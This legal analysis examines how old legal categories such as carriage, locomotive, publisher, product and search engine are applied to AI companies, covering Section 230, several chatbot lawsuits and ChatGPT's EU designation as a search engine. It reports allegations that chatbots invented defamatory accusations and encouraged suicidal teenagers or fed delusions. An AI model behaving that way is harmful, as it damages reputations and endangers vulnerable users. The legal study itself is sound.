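# Old legal categories and AI: how regulation assigns duties and where it misplaces them

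## Legal categories, regulatory perimeters and misplaced duties

Most of the legal duties that bind AI companies come from categories older than AI. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote rules for publishers, search engines, consumer products, medical devices, telephone carriers and licensed financial advisers. Courts and regulators now have to decide which of these categories, if any, an AI system fits. An inherited category is a legal class written for an earlier technology or trade and applied to a later one.

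A product's legal category determines the duties attached to it. The maker of a medical device may need a regulator's approval before selling it, whereas a publisher needs no approval but can be held liable in court for what it prints. Two services that do the same thing for a user, which lawyers call functional equivalence, can therefore carry quite different duties.

### The parts of a rule

A regulatory rule has four parts: a category of persons or things, a trigger that makes the duty begin, a duty-holder who must act, and the duty itself. For example, anyone who took a carriage over the bridge at Swinford, on the Thames, had to pay a toll. "Carriage" is the category, crossing is the trigger, the traveller is the duty-holder and payment is the duty. In *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), an English court had to decide whether the toll applied to bicycles. The judge, Bigham, accepted that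 the framers of the Act had never contemplated a bicycle, but held that it was a carriage because it carries a man and sometimes his luggage. Cyclists therefore had to pay, because the court read the category broadly and left the other three parts unchanged. The ruling depended on the wording of that Act, so it did not settle whether a bicycle was a carriage under other laws.

A law's regulatory perimeter is the boundary around the persons, things and activities to which its duties apply. Drafters can draw it around what someone does (an activity-based rule) or around the firm that does it (an entity-based rule). *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) defines the two more strictly for banking and finance. An activity-based measure constrains one activity by reference to that activity alone, such as an operating standard for payment services that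 applies regardless of the provider's other business. An entity-based measure constrains a combination of activities inside one firm. The paper's standard example is the minimum capital that a bank must hold, which ties how the bank funds itself to the risks it takes in lending.

Regulating by type of firm and regulating by activity leave different gaps, as IMF staff (2014) showed with a grid of activities and types of firm. If a law covers only banks, it does not cover lending that moves from banks to investment funds. A rule on lending would still apply after that move, but it would miss the same firms if they turned to an activity the rule does not name.

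AI policy has also drawn regulatory perimeters around models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against this approach using the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released that same month. This small model, trained to reason before answering, could beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would rather draw the perimeter around large developers, identified for instance by yearly spending on AI research. That would cover o1-mini, because OpenAI spends so much. But spending is also a proxy, and the rule would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build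 a dangerous model.

Several firms are usually involved in producing an AI system's answer. The developer trains the model. An application provider builds a service on it, adding instructions, data and other software. The deployer uses that service in its own work, and the user types the question or reads the result. For example, a laboratory might train a model, a software company turn it into a note-taking tool for doctors, a clinic buy the tool, and a doctor rely on the notes. One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, and a person who uses it at home deals with no deployer.

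What triggers a legal duty determines who in this chain has to act. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that rules about models put the burden on the developer, while rules about uses put it on deployers first. Some of the deployers' burden still reaches the developer, because customers who face heavy compliance costs are slower to adopt the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a system's abilities and risks depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and the developer may know little about either.

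### How a category comes to cover a new thing

Courts extend categories by analogy, one dispute at a time. In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) explains that a judge can treat two cases as relevantly alike for modest reasons, without a full theory. This lets courts decide quickly but can make the law erratic. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) gives an example from the early railways. When trains in Illinois injured animals, the state's supreme court had to decide whether a rail line was more like a public highway or private land. It chose the highway, so the railway had no duty to fence its track. A later decision rejected the highway analogy, but the railway won that case too.

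A regulator can extend a definition already in its statute faster than a legislature can pass a new law, but the extension lasts only as long as the courts accept it. In 1995 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took the view that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease. It reasoned that an employer who turned such a person away was "regarding" them as impaired. The Supreme Court later implicitly rejected this reading, Bennett Moses reports, because the Act refers to an impairment that "limits" a person, in the present tense. Congress dealt with genetic discrimination in a separate statute in 2008. The European designation of ChatGPT as a search engine is also a regulator's extension of an existing definition.

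Legislatures borrow old legal categories on a larger scale, by copying an older statute or by declaring that a new thing counts as an old one. The EU's AI Act took much of its structure from product safety law. A legislature that borrows this way takes on the old law's definitions, triggers and enforcement mechanisms together, including the parts that suited only the old subject.

Whichever body decides, someone first has to propose what AI resembles. In *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for or what effects it has, and notes the issues each one highlights.

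| If AI is like... | ...policymakers tend to look at |
|---|---|
| a product, or ordinary IT | procurement, product safety rules |
| a robot | physical harm, liability |
| a technology base for other systems | errors that pass into later models, developer liability |
| an adviser or therapist | confidentiality, loyalty to the user |
| electricity or fire | use across industries, inequality |
| a weapon of mass destruction | proliferation, tracing, terrorism |

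The product analogy has had the most influence on legislation in Europe. Maas criticizes it for missing risks that arise while a model is still in development, and for handling injuries to fundamental rights badly when they can't be described as harm to a consumer.

The pairings are Maas's own reading of the debate, and he did not measure what policymakers went on to do, so they don't show how much the analogies influence policy. He does cite one 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, though a majority of the second group still preferred law and order.

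An analogy can matter more in court, because the ruling may rest on it. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures, a description that would make copyright infringement easy to argue. Others answered that the model is more like an inspector who measures the paintings in a gallery, and that measuring a painting does not copy it.

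### The motor car as a locomotive

Nineteenth-century British road law shows the full course of an inherited legal category, from the first stretched definition to the new statute. In the 1860s Parliament made rules for road locomotives, which in practice meant heavy steam engines hauling wagons. The 1865 Act, as quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, covered any locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". It required at least three people to work the engine, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards in front with a red flag to warn riders and drivers of horses. An 1878 amendment reduced the distance in England to twenty yards and dropped the flag requirement, although ministers were still describing the flag to Parliament in 1896.

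The words "any other than Animal Power" covered far more than traction engines. In the early 1880s Sir Thomas Parkyns was fined one shilling for riding a steam-powered tricycle on the road. He appealed on the ground that no such machine had existed when Parliament passed the law, and lost. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Harris told the House of Lords when introducing a reform bill in April 1896 that the courts had gone on to apply the definition to every vehicle not moved by a man's legs or a horse. Under that reading, a motorised tricycle legally needed three men in attendance.

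In Hansard, Henry Chaplin, the minister who took the bill through the Commons, listed the requirements other than attendants: a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns; wheels at least three inches wide; county by-laws on hours of use and on bridges; and a £10 licence, which an owner had to buy again for every county. Most of this made sense for an engine of about ten tons, which could break up a country road, but very little of it did for a light petrol carriage. G. J. Shaw Lefevre, the minister who had brought in an earlier bill in 1895, said that Parliament had passed the Act mainly for engines that pulled loads, and that it "practically prohibited" the new carriages. According to Hansard, he added that one had just run from Paris to Bordeaux at fifteen miles an hour, and that such vehicles frightened horses no more than ordinary traffic did. That October, the engineer John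 Henry Knight drove his own petrol car through Farnham in Surrey and faced prosecution for having no licence and no man in front with a flag.

In August 1896, the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act* gave the motor car its own legal category, the "light locomotive", defined as a vehicle under three tons that drew no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible vapour. The Act exempted light locomotives from the old locomotive rules, and instead required a lamp and a bell and set a speed limit of fourteen miles an hour. The section that created this category also provided that a light locomotive "shall be deemed to be a carriage" under every other Act, so the whole law of horse-drawn carriages applied as well.

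Lord Harris admitted that the government was legislating "somewhat in the dark". The weight limit rose from two tons to four before being set at three. When one member wanted a speed limit of ten miles an hour instead of fourteen, Chaplin asked him not to press the point because, Hansard reports, the subject was new and more experience would help. Anthony Mundella, a former minister, wanted to keep speeds and wheel widths out of the statute so that officials could adapt them as the invention developed. Parliament adopted part of this approach, fixing a maximum speed but letting the Local Government Board set lower limits and regulate construction and use. The Act came roughly fifteen years after the tricycle case.

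### Where duties go wrong

Bennett Moses finds four kinds of legal problem that recur after technological change, in fields as different as railways and fertility treatment. One is that new conduct may need its own law, as some people thought in vitro fertilisation did. Another is that existing law may become uncertain. For example, a rule that gave custody to the "mother" became ambiguous once one woman could supply the egg and another bear the child.

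A rule may also cover too much or too little for its purpose. The Locomotive Acts covered too much once light vehicles appeared. An American rule of evidence covered too little because it admitted business records only in the original or the first permanent copy. A computer that keeps updating its files retains neither, and many courts responded by altering the rule.

The remaining problem is obsolescence. Barbed wire, for example, made the fencing statutes of some American states obsolete. These statutes were meant to keep the range open for herds, so they let a farmer claim for damage by stray cattle only if he had put up a proper fence. When fencing became cheap, farmers enclosed large tracts and the statutes stopped protecting the range. Writers disagree about whether technology-neutral drafting can prevent such failures. Bennett Moses doubts it, while *Law Proofing the Future* (2026)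 argues for general common-law rules over bespoke statutes.

Her scheme compares a rule with a technology. Because AI services involve a chain of firms, it is also necessary to ask who must do what, and when. A duty is misplaced when it gets any of this wrong, which can happen in four ways.

*No one holds the duty.* As the Supreme Court read the disability statute, it did not bar employers from rejecting a healthy applicant because of a worrying genetic test. The harm resembled the one Congress had legislated against, but the statute's definition of disability did not cover it.

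*The duty holder lacks the information or control needed to carry out the duty.* In 1842 an American court held that railway workers assumed the risks of their job, partly because it thought they were best placed to take care. Air brakes and automatic couplers changed that, because only the companies could fit them. In 1890, 16,287 of 94,787 new American freight cars had train brakes, and the companies had little legal reason to install more. Congress required safety equipment in 1893 and barred railways without it from using the assumption-of-risk defence. A clinic that had to vouch for the training data of a model it rents would be in much the same position as those workers.

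*The duty was meant for another hazard.* The man walking in front of the tricycle, for example, could carry out his duty perfectly well, but it protected almost nobody.

*The duty starts at the wrong moment.* Duties under European product law usually begin when a product is placed on the market, meaning first supplied to others. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if AI models develop dangerous properties, these will probably appear during training. A duty to test that begins at first supply would come too late to prevent harm inside the laboratory. The law can also make the opposite mistake and impose a duty on an experiment that nobody will ever sell.

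Lawmakers leave some services outside a perimeter on purpose, because the burden of a duty would outweigh its benefit or because another law already covers them. These are deliberate exemptions, whereas a gap is an exclusion that lawmakers did not foresee. One provision of the 1896 bill contained both. Its promoters openly intended to free light locomotives from the flag-era rules. But the Earl of Morley pointed out in the Lords that the bill also removed them from the only Act that charged tolls on road locomotives. Other tolls were based on the number of horses, so a car would cross every toll bridge free. Hansard records him saying that this was "obviously not the intention" of the promoters.

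The debate distinguishes the two exclusions, but the text of the provision does not. For AI too, the best evidence is usually some sign that lawmakers considered the case and chose to leave it out. That evidence can become outdated. As Bennett Moses points out, a poor fit between a rule and its purpose is usually deliberate if it dates from the drafting, but a later technology can upset the balance that the drafters struck. Her argument applies to both exemptions and duties. Lawmakers may have excluded a whole trade for reasons that were true of the firms they knew, and an AI company that now fits the wording of the exclusion benefits from it even though nobody decided to exempt AI.

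## Publisher or product: who answers in American courts for what a chatbot says

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to keep online services from being treated as the publishers of their users' words, after two New York courts had disagreed about whether such a service was a publisher. Chatbot companies also run online services, but their own models produce the words, a case Congress had no reason to consider at the time.

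### Publishers, distributors and hosts

American defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and how easily they win depends partly on the defendant's role. A newspaper is a publisher because it chooses and edits what it prints, so it can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter just as the reader can. A bookshop is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book on its shelves contained a libel. A telephone company only carries the call and is hardly ever liable.

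In the early 1990s it was unclear which of these roles an online service had. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a newsletter that an outside firm wrote and uploaded to one of CompuServe's forums. The makers of a rival news service sued CompuServe over remarks the newsletter made about them. CompuServe had no opportunity to read Rumorville before its subscribers did. The federal judge compared the service to a library and ruled for CompuServe because it was a distributor with no reason to know of the remarks.

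Prodigy, an online service, advertised itself as family-oriented. It issued rules on what users could post, ran software that screened for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. An anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. (The firm's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state court held that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled its boards. Under that ruling, a service that moderated its boards faced more liability than one that did not.

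Congress reversed the Prodigy result with Section 230(c)(1). Under it, courts may not treat anyone who runs or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or a forum, as the "publisher or speaker" of material that came from "another information content provider". A company that hosts other people's posts can now moderate them or leave them alone without becoming liable as their publisher. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a host keeps this protection even after someone complains about a post. The person who wrote the post remains liable.

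### Quotation, summary and invention

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains that a defendant using Section 230 has to show that it runs or uses an interactive computer service and that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker. A chatbot company sued for defamation can probably show both. It also has to show that someone else provided the information, which is much harder. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, quotes the statute's definition of an information content provider, which covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One text can have several providers, and a company that is one of them loses the protection.

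Suppose a local news site wrongly reports that police questioned a dentist about insurance fraud and released her without charge. When a user asks a chatbot about her, it finds the page and quotes the sentence word for word, with a link. Because the news site provided the information, the chatbot company is in a similar position to a search engine showing an extract, and Section 230 should protect it.

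A summary is harder to classify. The model writes every word of it, which suggests that the company is responsible "in part". But in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether a service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. A faithful summary only repeats the site's accusation, so the company has a respectable argument for immunity. If the summary mentions the questioning but leaves out the release, the model's omission adds to the damage.

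Suppose a chatbot's answer includes a guilty plea that appears on no website. Nobody else provided that information, so there is no one else to hold responsible under the statute. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, takes this view and explains why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

Some of the closest rulings concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs sued over fraudulent investment ads. In March 2026 the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares this with *Suddeth v. Meta*, from the same month, in which the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs complained about Meta's algorithm amplifying ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs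 still lost a few months later, because the court held that federal securities law displaced their claims. In an earlier case, described in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. So far, trial courts have protected companies that use AI to sort or remove other people's content, but have been unwilling to protect a company whose AI helps write it.

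Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it does cover. In August 2026, in litigation against social media companies, the Ninth Circuit held that the section is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *Section 230 stories*, object that the section was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases as early as possible, before legal costs mounted.

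### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated American radio show about gun rights. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board Riehl sat. ChatGPT's early replies included warnings that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period of the complaint. After several more attempts, it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious from the start and knew within ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

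Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her order at length. First, she found that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with his experience of ChatGPT and the warnings he had seen, would not have taken it as fact. Second, she found that OpenAI was not at fault. Third, she found that Walters could not recover damages. He had conceded that he suffered none, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

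The finding on fault matters most for other cases. An ordinary plaintiff has to prove at least negligence, which in defamation means falling short of the care that a reasonable publisher takes. That standard works for a newspaper because an editor can testify that reporters normally call the person they are about to accuse. Nobody at OpenAI could check each answer before the user reads it, so a court has to look at how the company built the system and what warnings it gave. Walters produced no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Goldman notes that OpenAI more or less sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

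Walters also argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent in itself. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which amounts to strict liability.

Public figures such as Walters must also prove "actual malice" under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The knowledge must belong to a person responsible for the publication. At a newspaper that could be the reporter or the editor, but nobody at OpenAI saw the sentence about Walters before Riehl did. A public figure can therefore rarely win a case over the first false output, however damaging.

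Walters v OpenAI is a weak guide to future cases because, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* points out, it is one trial court's view of unusual facts. The disclaimers helped OpenAI because the only reader already distrusted the answer. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the disclaimer argument to weaken as people rely more on chatbots at work and stop checking what they read.

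### *Starbuck v. Google*

Unlike Walters, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained before suing. He began objecting publicly in December 2023 to false statements by Google's chatbot Bard, and in July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. His suit covers 22 outputs from the weeks after the letters. According to *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Delaware judge Meghan Adams's opinion, the outputs included accusations of sexual assault, a fictitious ex-wife, a criminal record and a part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Google did not contend that any of them was true.

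On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams said that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing the evidence, whereas a Delaware complaint only has to describe a claim that could possibly succeed. She would not assume that Google's disclaimers had reached the readers in question. Delaware also does not require a plaintiff to prove that a reader believed the statement. She relied partly on the letters in deciding the actual malice issue, because the people responsible for the chatbot might have read them and done nothing.

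The ruling is limited. Google assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question, and Google's three arguments did not include Section 230. Some of the evidence is also weak. Google's chatbot was the source of both Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him and the claim that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. Chatbots don't normally have access to such records, so these answers may well be made up too. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but left it for the evidence stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it.

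If the letters prove malice, chatbot companies will be in roughly the position of the old distributor, who became liable after learning what was in the book. But the book stayed the same after the complaint, whereas Google's chatbot generated a new accusation almost every time. People at Google may not learn from a letter about an invented assault that the next answer will contain an invented shooting. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they listed.

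### From false statements to defective designs

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation, so it does not help the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Such families have turned to product liability law, under which manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause.

Technology companies saw the danger of product liability early. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Google's lawyer Lisa Blatt was worried about product liability claims over design choices, and she told the justices, "I'm not worried about the defamation claim". Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, considers this the most telling moment of the argument.

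Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is present in every copy. Most courts judge it by weighing the risks of the design against its usefulness, and some require the plaintiff to describe a safer alternative. Under an older test, which some plaintiffs still use, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For warnings, courts ask whether the maker gave reasonable notice of dangers users would not see for themselves.

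Product liability applies only if a chatbot counts as a product. Courts have traditionally excluded services, partly to keep doctors, accountants and other professionals out of strict liability, and have often required a physical object. A chatbot is intangible and gives something like advice, so it fits neither test well. Sharkey would drop these tests and treat AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. That would be a large change. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit still held that the ideas in the book were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished them because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. People use chatbots both as tools and as sources of ideas.

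### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk with AI characters. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had allegedly become obsessed with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* and told the app's characters about suicidal thoughts. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

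The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. They argued, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that Character.AI was software rather than a tangible good and that the First Amendment protected its output. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. Failure to check users' ages is a defect of this kind.

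Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, so Payne (2025), in *judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free-speech rights*, correctly reports that the rejection holds "at least for now". Conway did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive the output. She dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the claims against Google continue. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that she did not address Section 230.

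The defendants asked to appeal the ruling before trial, and Conway refused permission in July 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, as did families in other states. Scenarica's *The Warning Label* notes that the settlement ended the case before an appellate court could review it. Conway's opinion therefore binds no other judge, though lawyers on both sides of later cases cite it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the rulings of 2026

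Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discussed suicide with him for months, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages while the conversations continued. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their product claim as based on consumer expectations, meaning that an ordinary customer would have expected ChatGPT to perform more safely. The Raines also claim negligence and a failure to warn. OpenAI has answered that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times.

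The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on January 30, 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such suits to proceed together. The court calls them the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but that name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and reinforced delusions. The cases are moving slowly, and in August 2026 the court was still appointing the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

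Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions before he killed his mother and then himself. One is part of the coordinated state proceeding, and the other is in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the federal suit or pause it while the state case went ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

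OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", according to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Social media litigation is further along. A Los Angeles jury has found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health, and Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict. Meta argues that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A chatbot company can't easily make that argument, since its own system produces the content.

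### What each label requires of a developer

Suppose the dentist writes to the chatbot company about the invented guilty plea. If the company is a publisher, it should correct the statement, but it has no stored copy to correct. The model generates the statement anew each time, perhaps in different words and perhaps only in response to some questions. One crude remedy is to filter out the person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter blocks true statements along with false ones and affects everyone who shares the name. The duty to correct is therefore partly misplaced, because the company can suppress an answer but may be unable to make it reliably accurate.

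Product liability focuses on the design, which the developer does control. A company that expects such claims has reason to test how its model responds to a distressed user in the fiftieth message as well as the first, compare those responses with a safer design's, and tell parents what it found. Its duties continue after release. Sharkey argues that developers who test a model and document the work beforehand must still address the risks that appear once people use it. But courts enforce these duties only after somebody is hurt, and the injury usually has to be physical, so product liability traditionally does not cover harm like the dentist's loss of patients.

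Sharkey would also make developers responsible for some dangers that other firms add. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others fitted later. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards if it learned that people were retraining it to produce abusive images. The analogy is loose, though, because *DeVries* was a maritime case and the Court confined the duty to products that require the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without the retraining.

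### The free speech objection

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that courts have long dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when a child died. Parents have sued and lost over rock songs and Dungeons & Dragons. The company also argued that a ruling for Garcia would infringe its users' right to receive speech, an argument AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* considers at length. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, supported the attempted appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and creating knowledge, and warns of the consequences of leaving its output unprotected. On this view, Conway was wrong to ask whether the model means anything by its words, because readers have the same interest in them either way.

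Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over conduct. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University takes this position in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, and Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it serves the same purpose. The argument works well for age checks, parental controls and time limits, which a company could add without changing the chatbot's output. It works much less well when the alleged defect is that the model agreed with a suicidal user. The safer design would then be a model that answers differently, and a jury that preferred that design would be judging what the chatbot said.

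Treating a chatbot's output as speech would not end these cases, because speech can still create liability. In defamation law, for example, the First Amendment limits liability by raising the standard of fault. Courts could do something similar for chatbots, perhaps by requiring proof that a company knew of a danger to vulnerable users and went ahead. Strict liability would be the hardest part of product law to defend, because it doesn't require proof of fault.

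### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress would settle the classification by defining AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could bring cases. A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability.

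The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress enacts it, judges will go on deciding case by case whether a chatbot is a product. Enactment would remove the argument that software is too intangible to qualify, but a defendant could still raise the constitutional objection that a particular design claim punishes speech.

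## Search engine or user-to-user service: chatbots under European and British online safety law

Section 230 and product liability matter once somebody sues. Online safety law in the European Union and the United Kingdom requires some online services to look for risks to their users and reduce them, and a regulator can fine a company that fails to do so even if nobody has sued. But lawmakers attached these duties to classes of service that they defined with search engines and social media in mind, so a chatbot's maker has these duties only if the chatbot fits one of those classes.

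### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act's heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, such as social networks, and very large online search engines. "Very large" means at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject in order to search "in principle, all websites", and that returns results in any format. Because any format is allowed, a chatbot's written answer can count as well as a list of links. The first version of ChatGPT fell outside the definition because it answered from its model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall arguing in 2023 that web access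 would bring it under the definition. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product. From 2024, both the European Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, treated ChatGPT as a search engine with the ordinary duties of one.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission moved ChatGPT to the top tier of the Digital Services Act. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the user threshold as the reason. ChatGPT was well above it, with a reported 159.1 million search users in the EU.

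OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which according to the Commission include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits, publish transparency reports and open its data to researchers. Vetted researchers can request data about systemic risks, and others, including nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the interface. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI had just announced that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, so it will also have to publish a repository of those ads. The Commission can fine a company that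 breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The label may have effects under other laws, such as the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the competitive conduct of dominant platforms. That Act lists search engines among the services it covers, but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could now face designation under it as well, if it meets the Act's separate thresholds.

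### Conversations that never search the web

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT which trains are running during a strike, and it searches the web to answer. She then talks to it for two hours about a break-up, and it opens no web pages. The Commission calls a product that does both a "hybrid service". The train question is plainly a search, but it is much less clear that the DSA's top-tier duties cover the conversation about the break-up.

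The definition suggests that they don't. Nobody is searching websites in the second conversation. The DSA also regulates intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find information that others provide, whereas here the model writes the words itself. (The same fact weakens a Section 230 defence in the United States.)

The Commission had earlier likewise designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention this to show that designating a mixed service without separating out its functions is normal practice, but it is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants ChatGPT's conversations covered. The DSA leaves private messaging out of its rules for platforms because it is correspondence between people who have chosen each other. The comparison with ChatGPT is therefore imperfect, since the company's own system supplies one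 side of the conversation.

The best argument for coverage comes from Article 34(1), which requires a designated company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a system, because it shares an interface with the search function and users can move between them without noticing. But a very broad reading of "related systems" would make the definition of a search engine almost pointless, because a single search button would bring everything else a company had built around it into scope. Failing that argument, they say OpenAI must at least examine how the model selects, ranks and cites sources. That would cover the answer about trains but not the break-up.

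### The British classes of service

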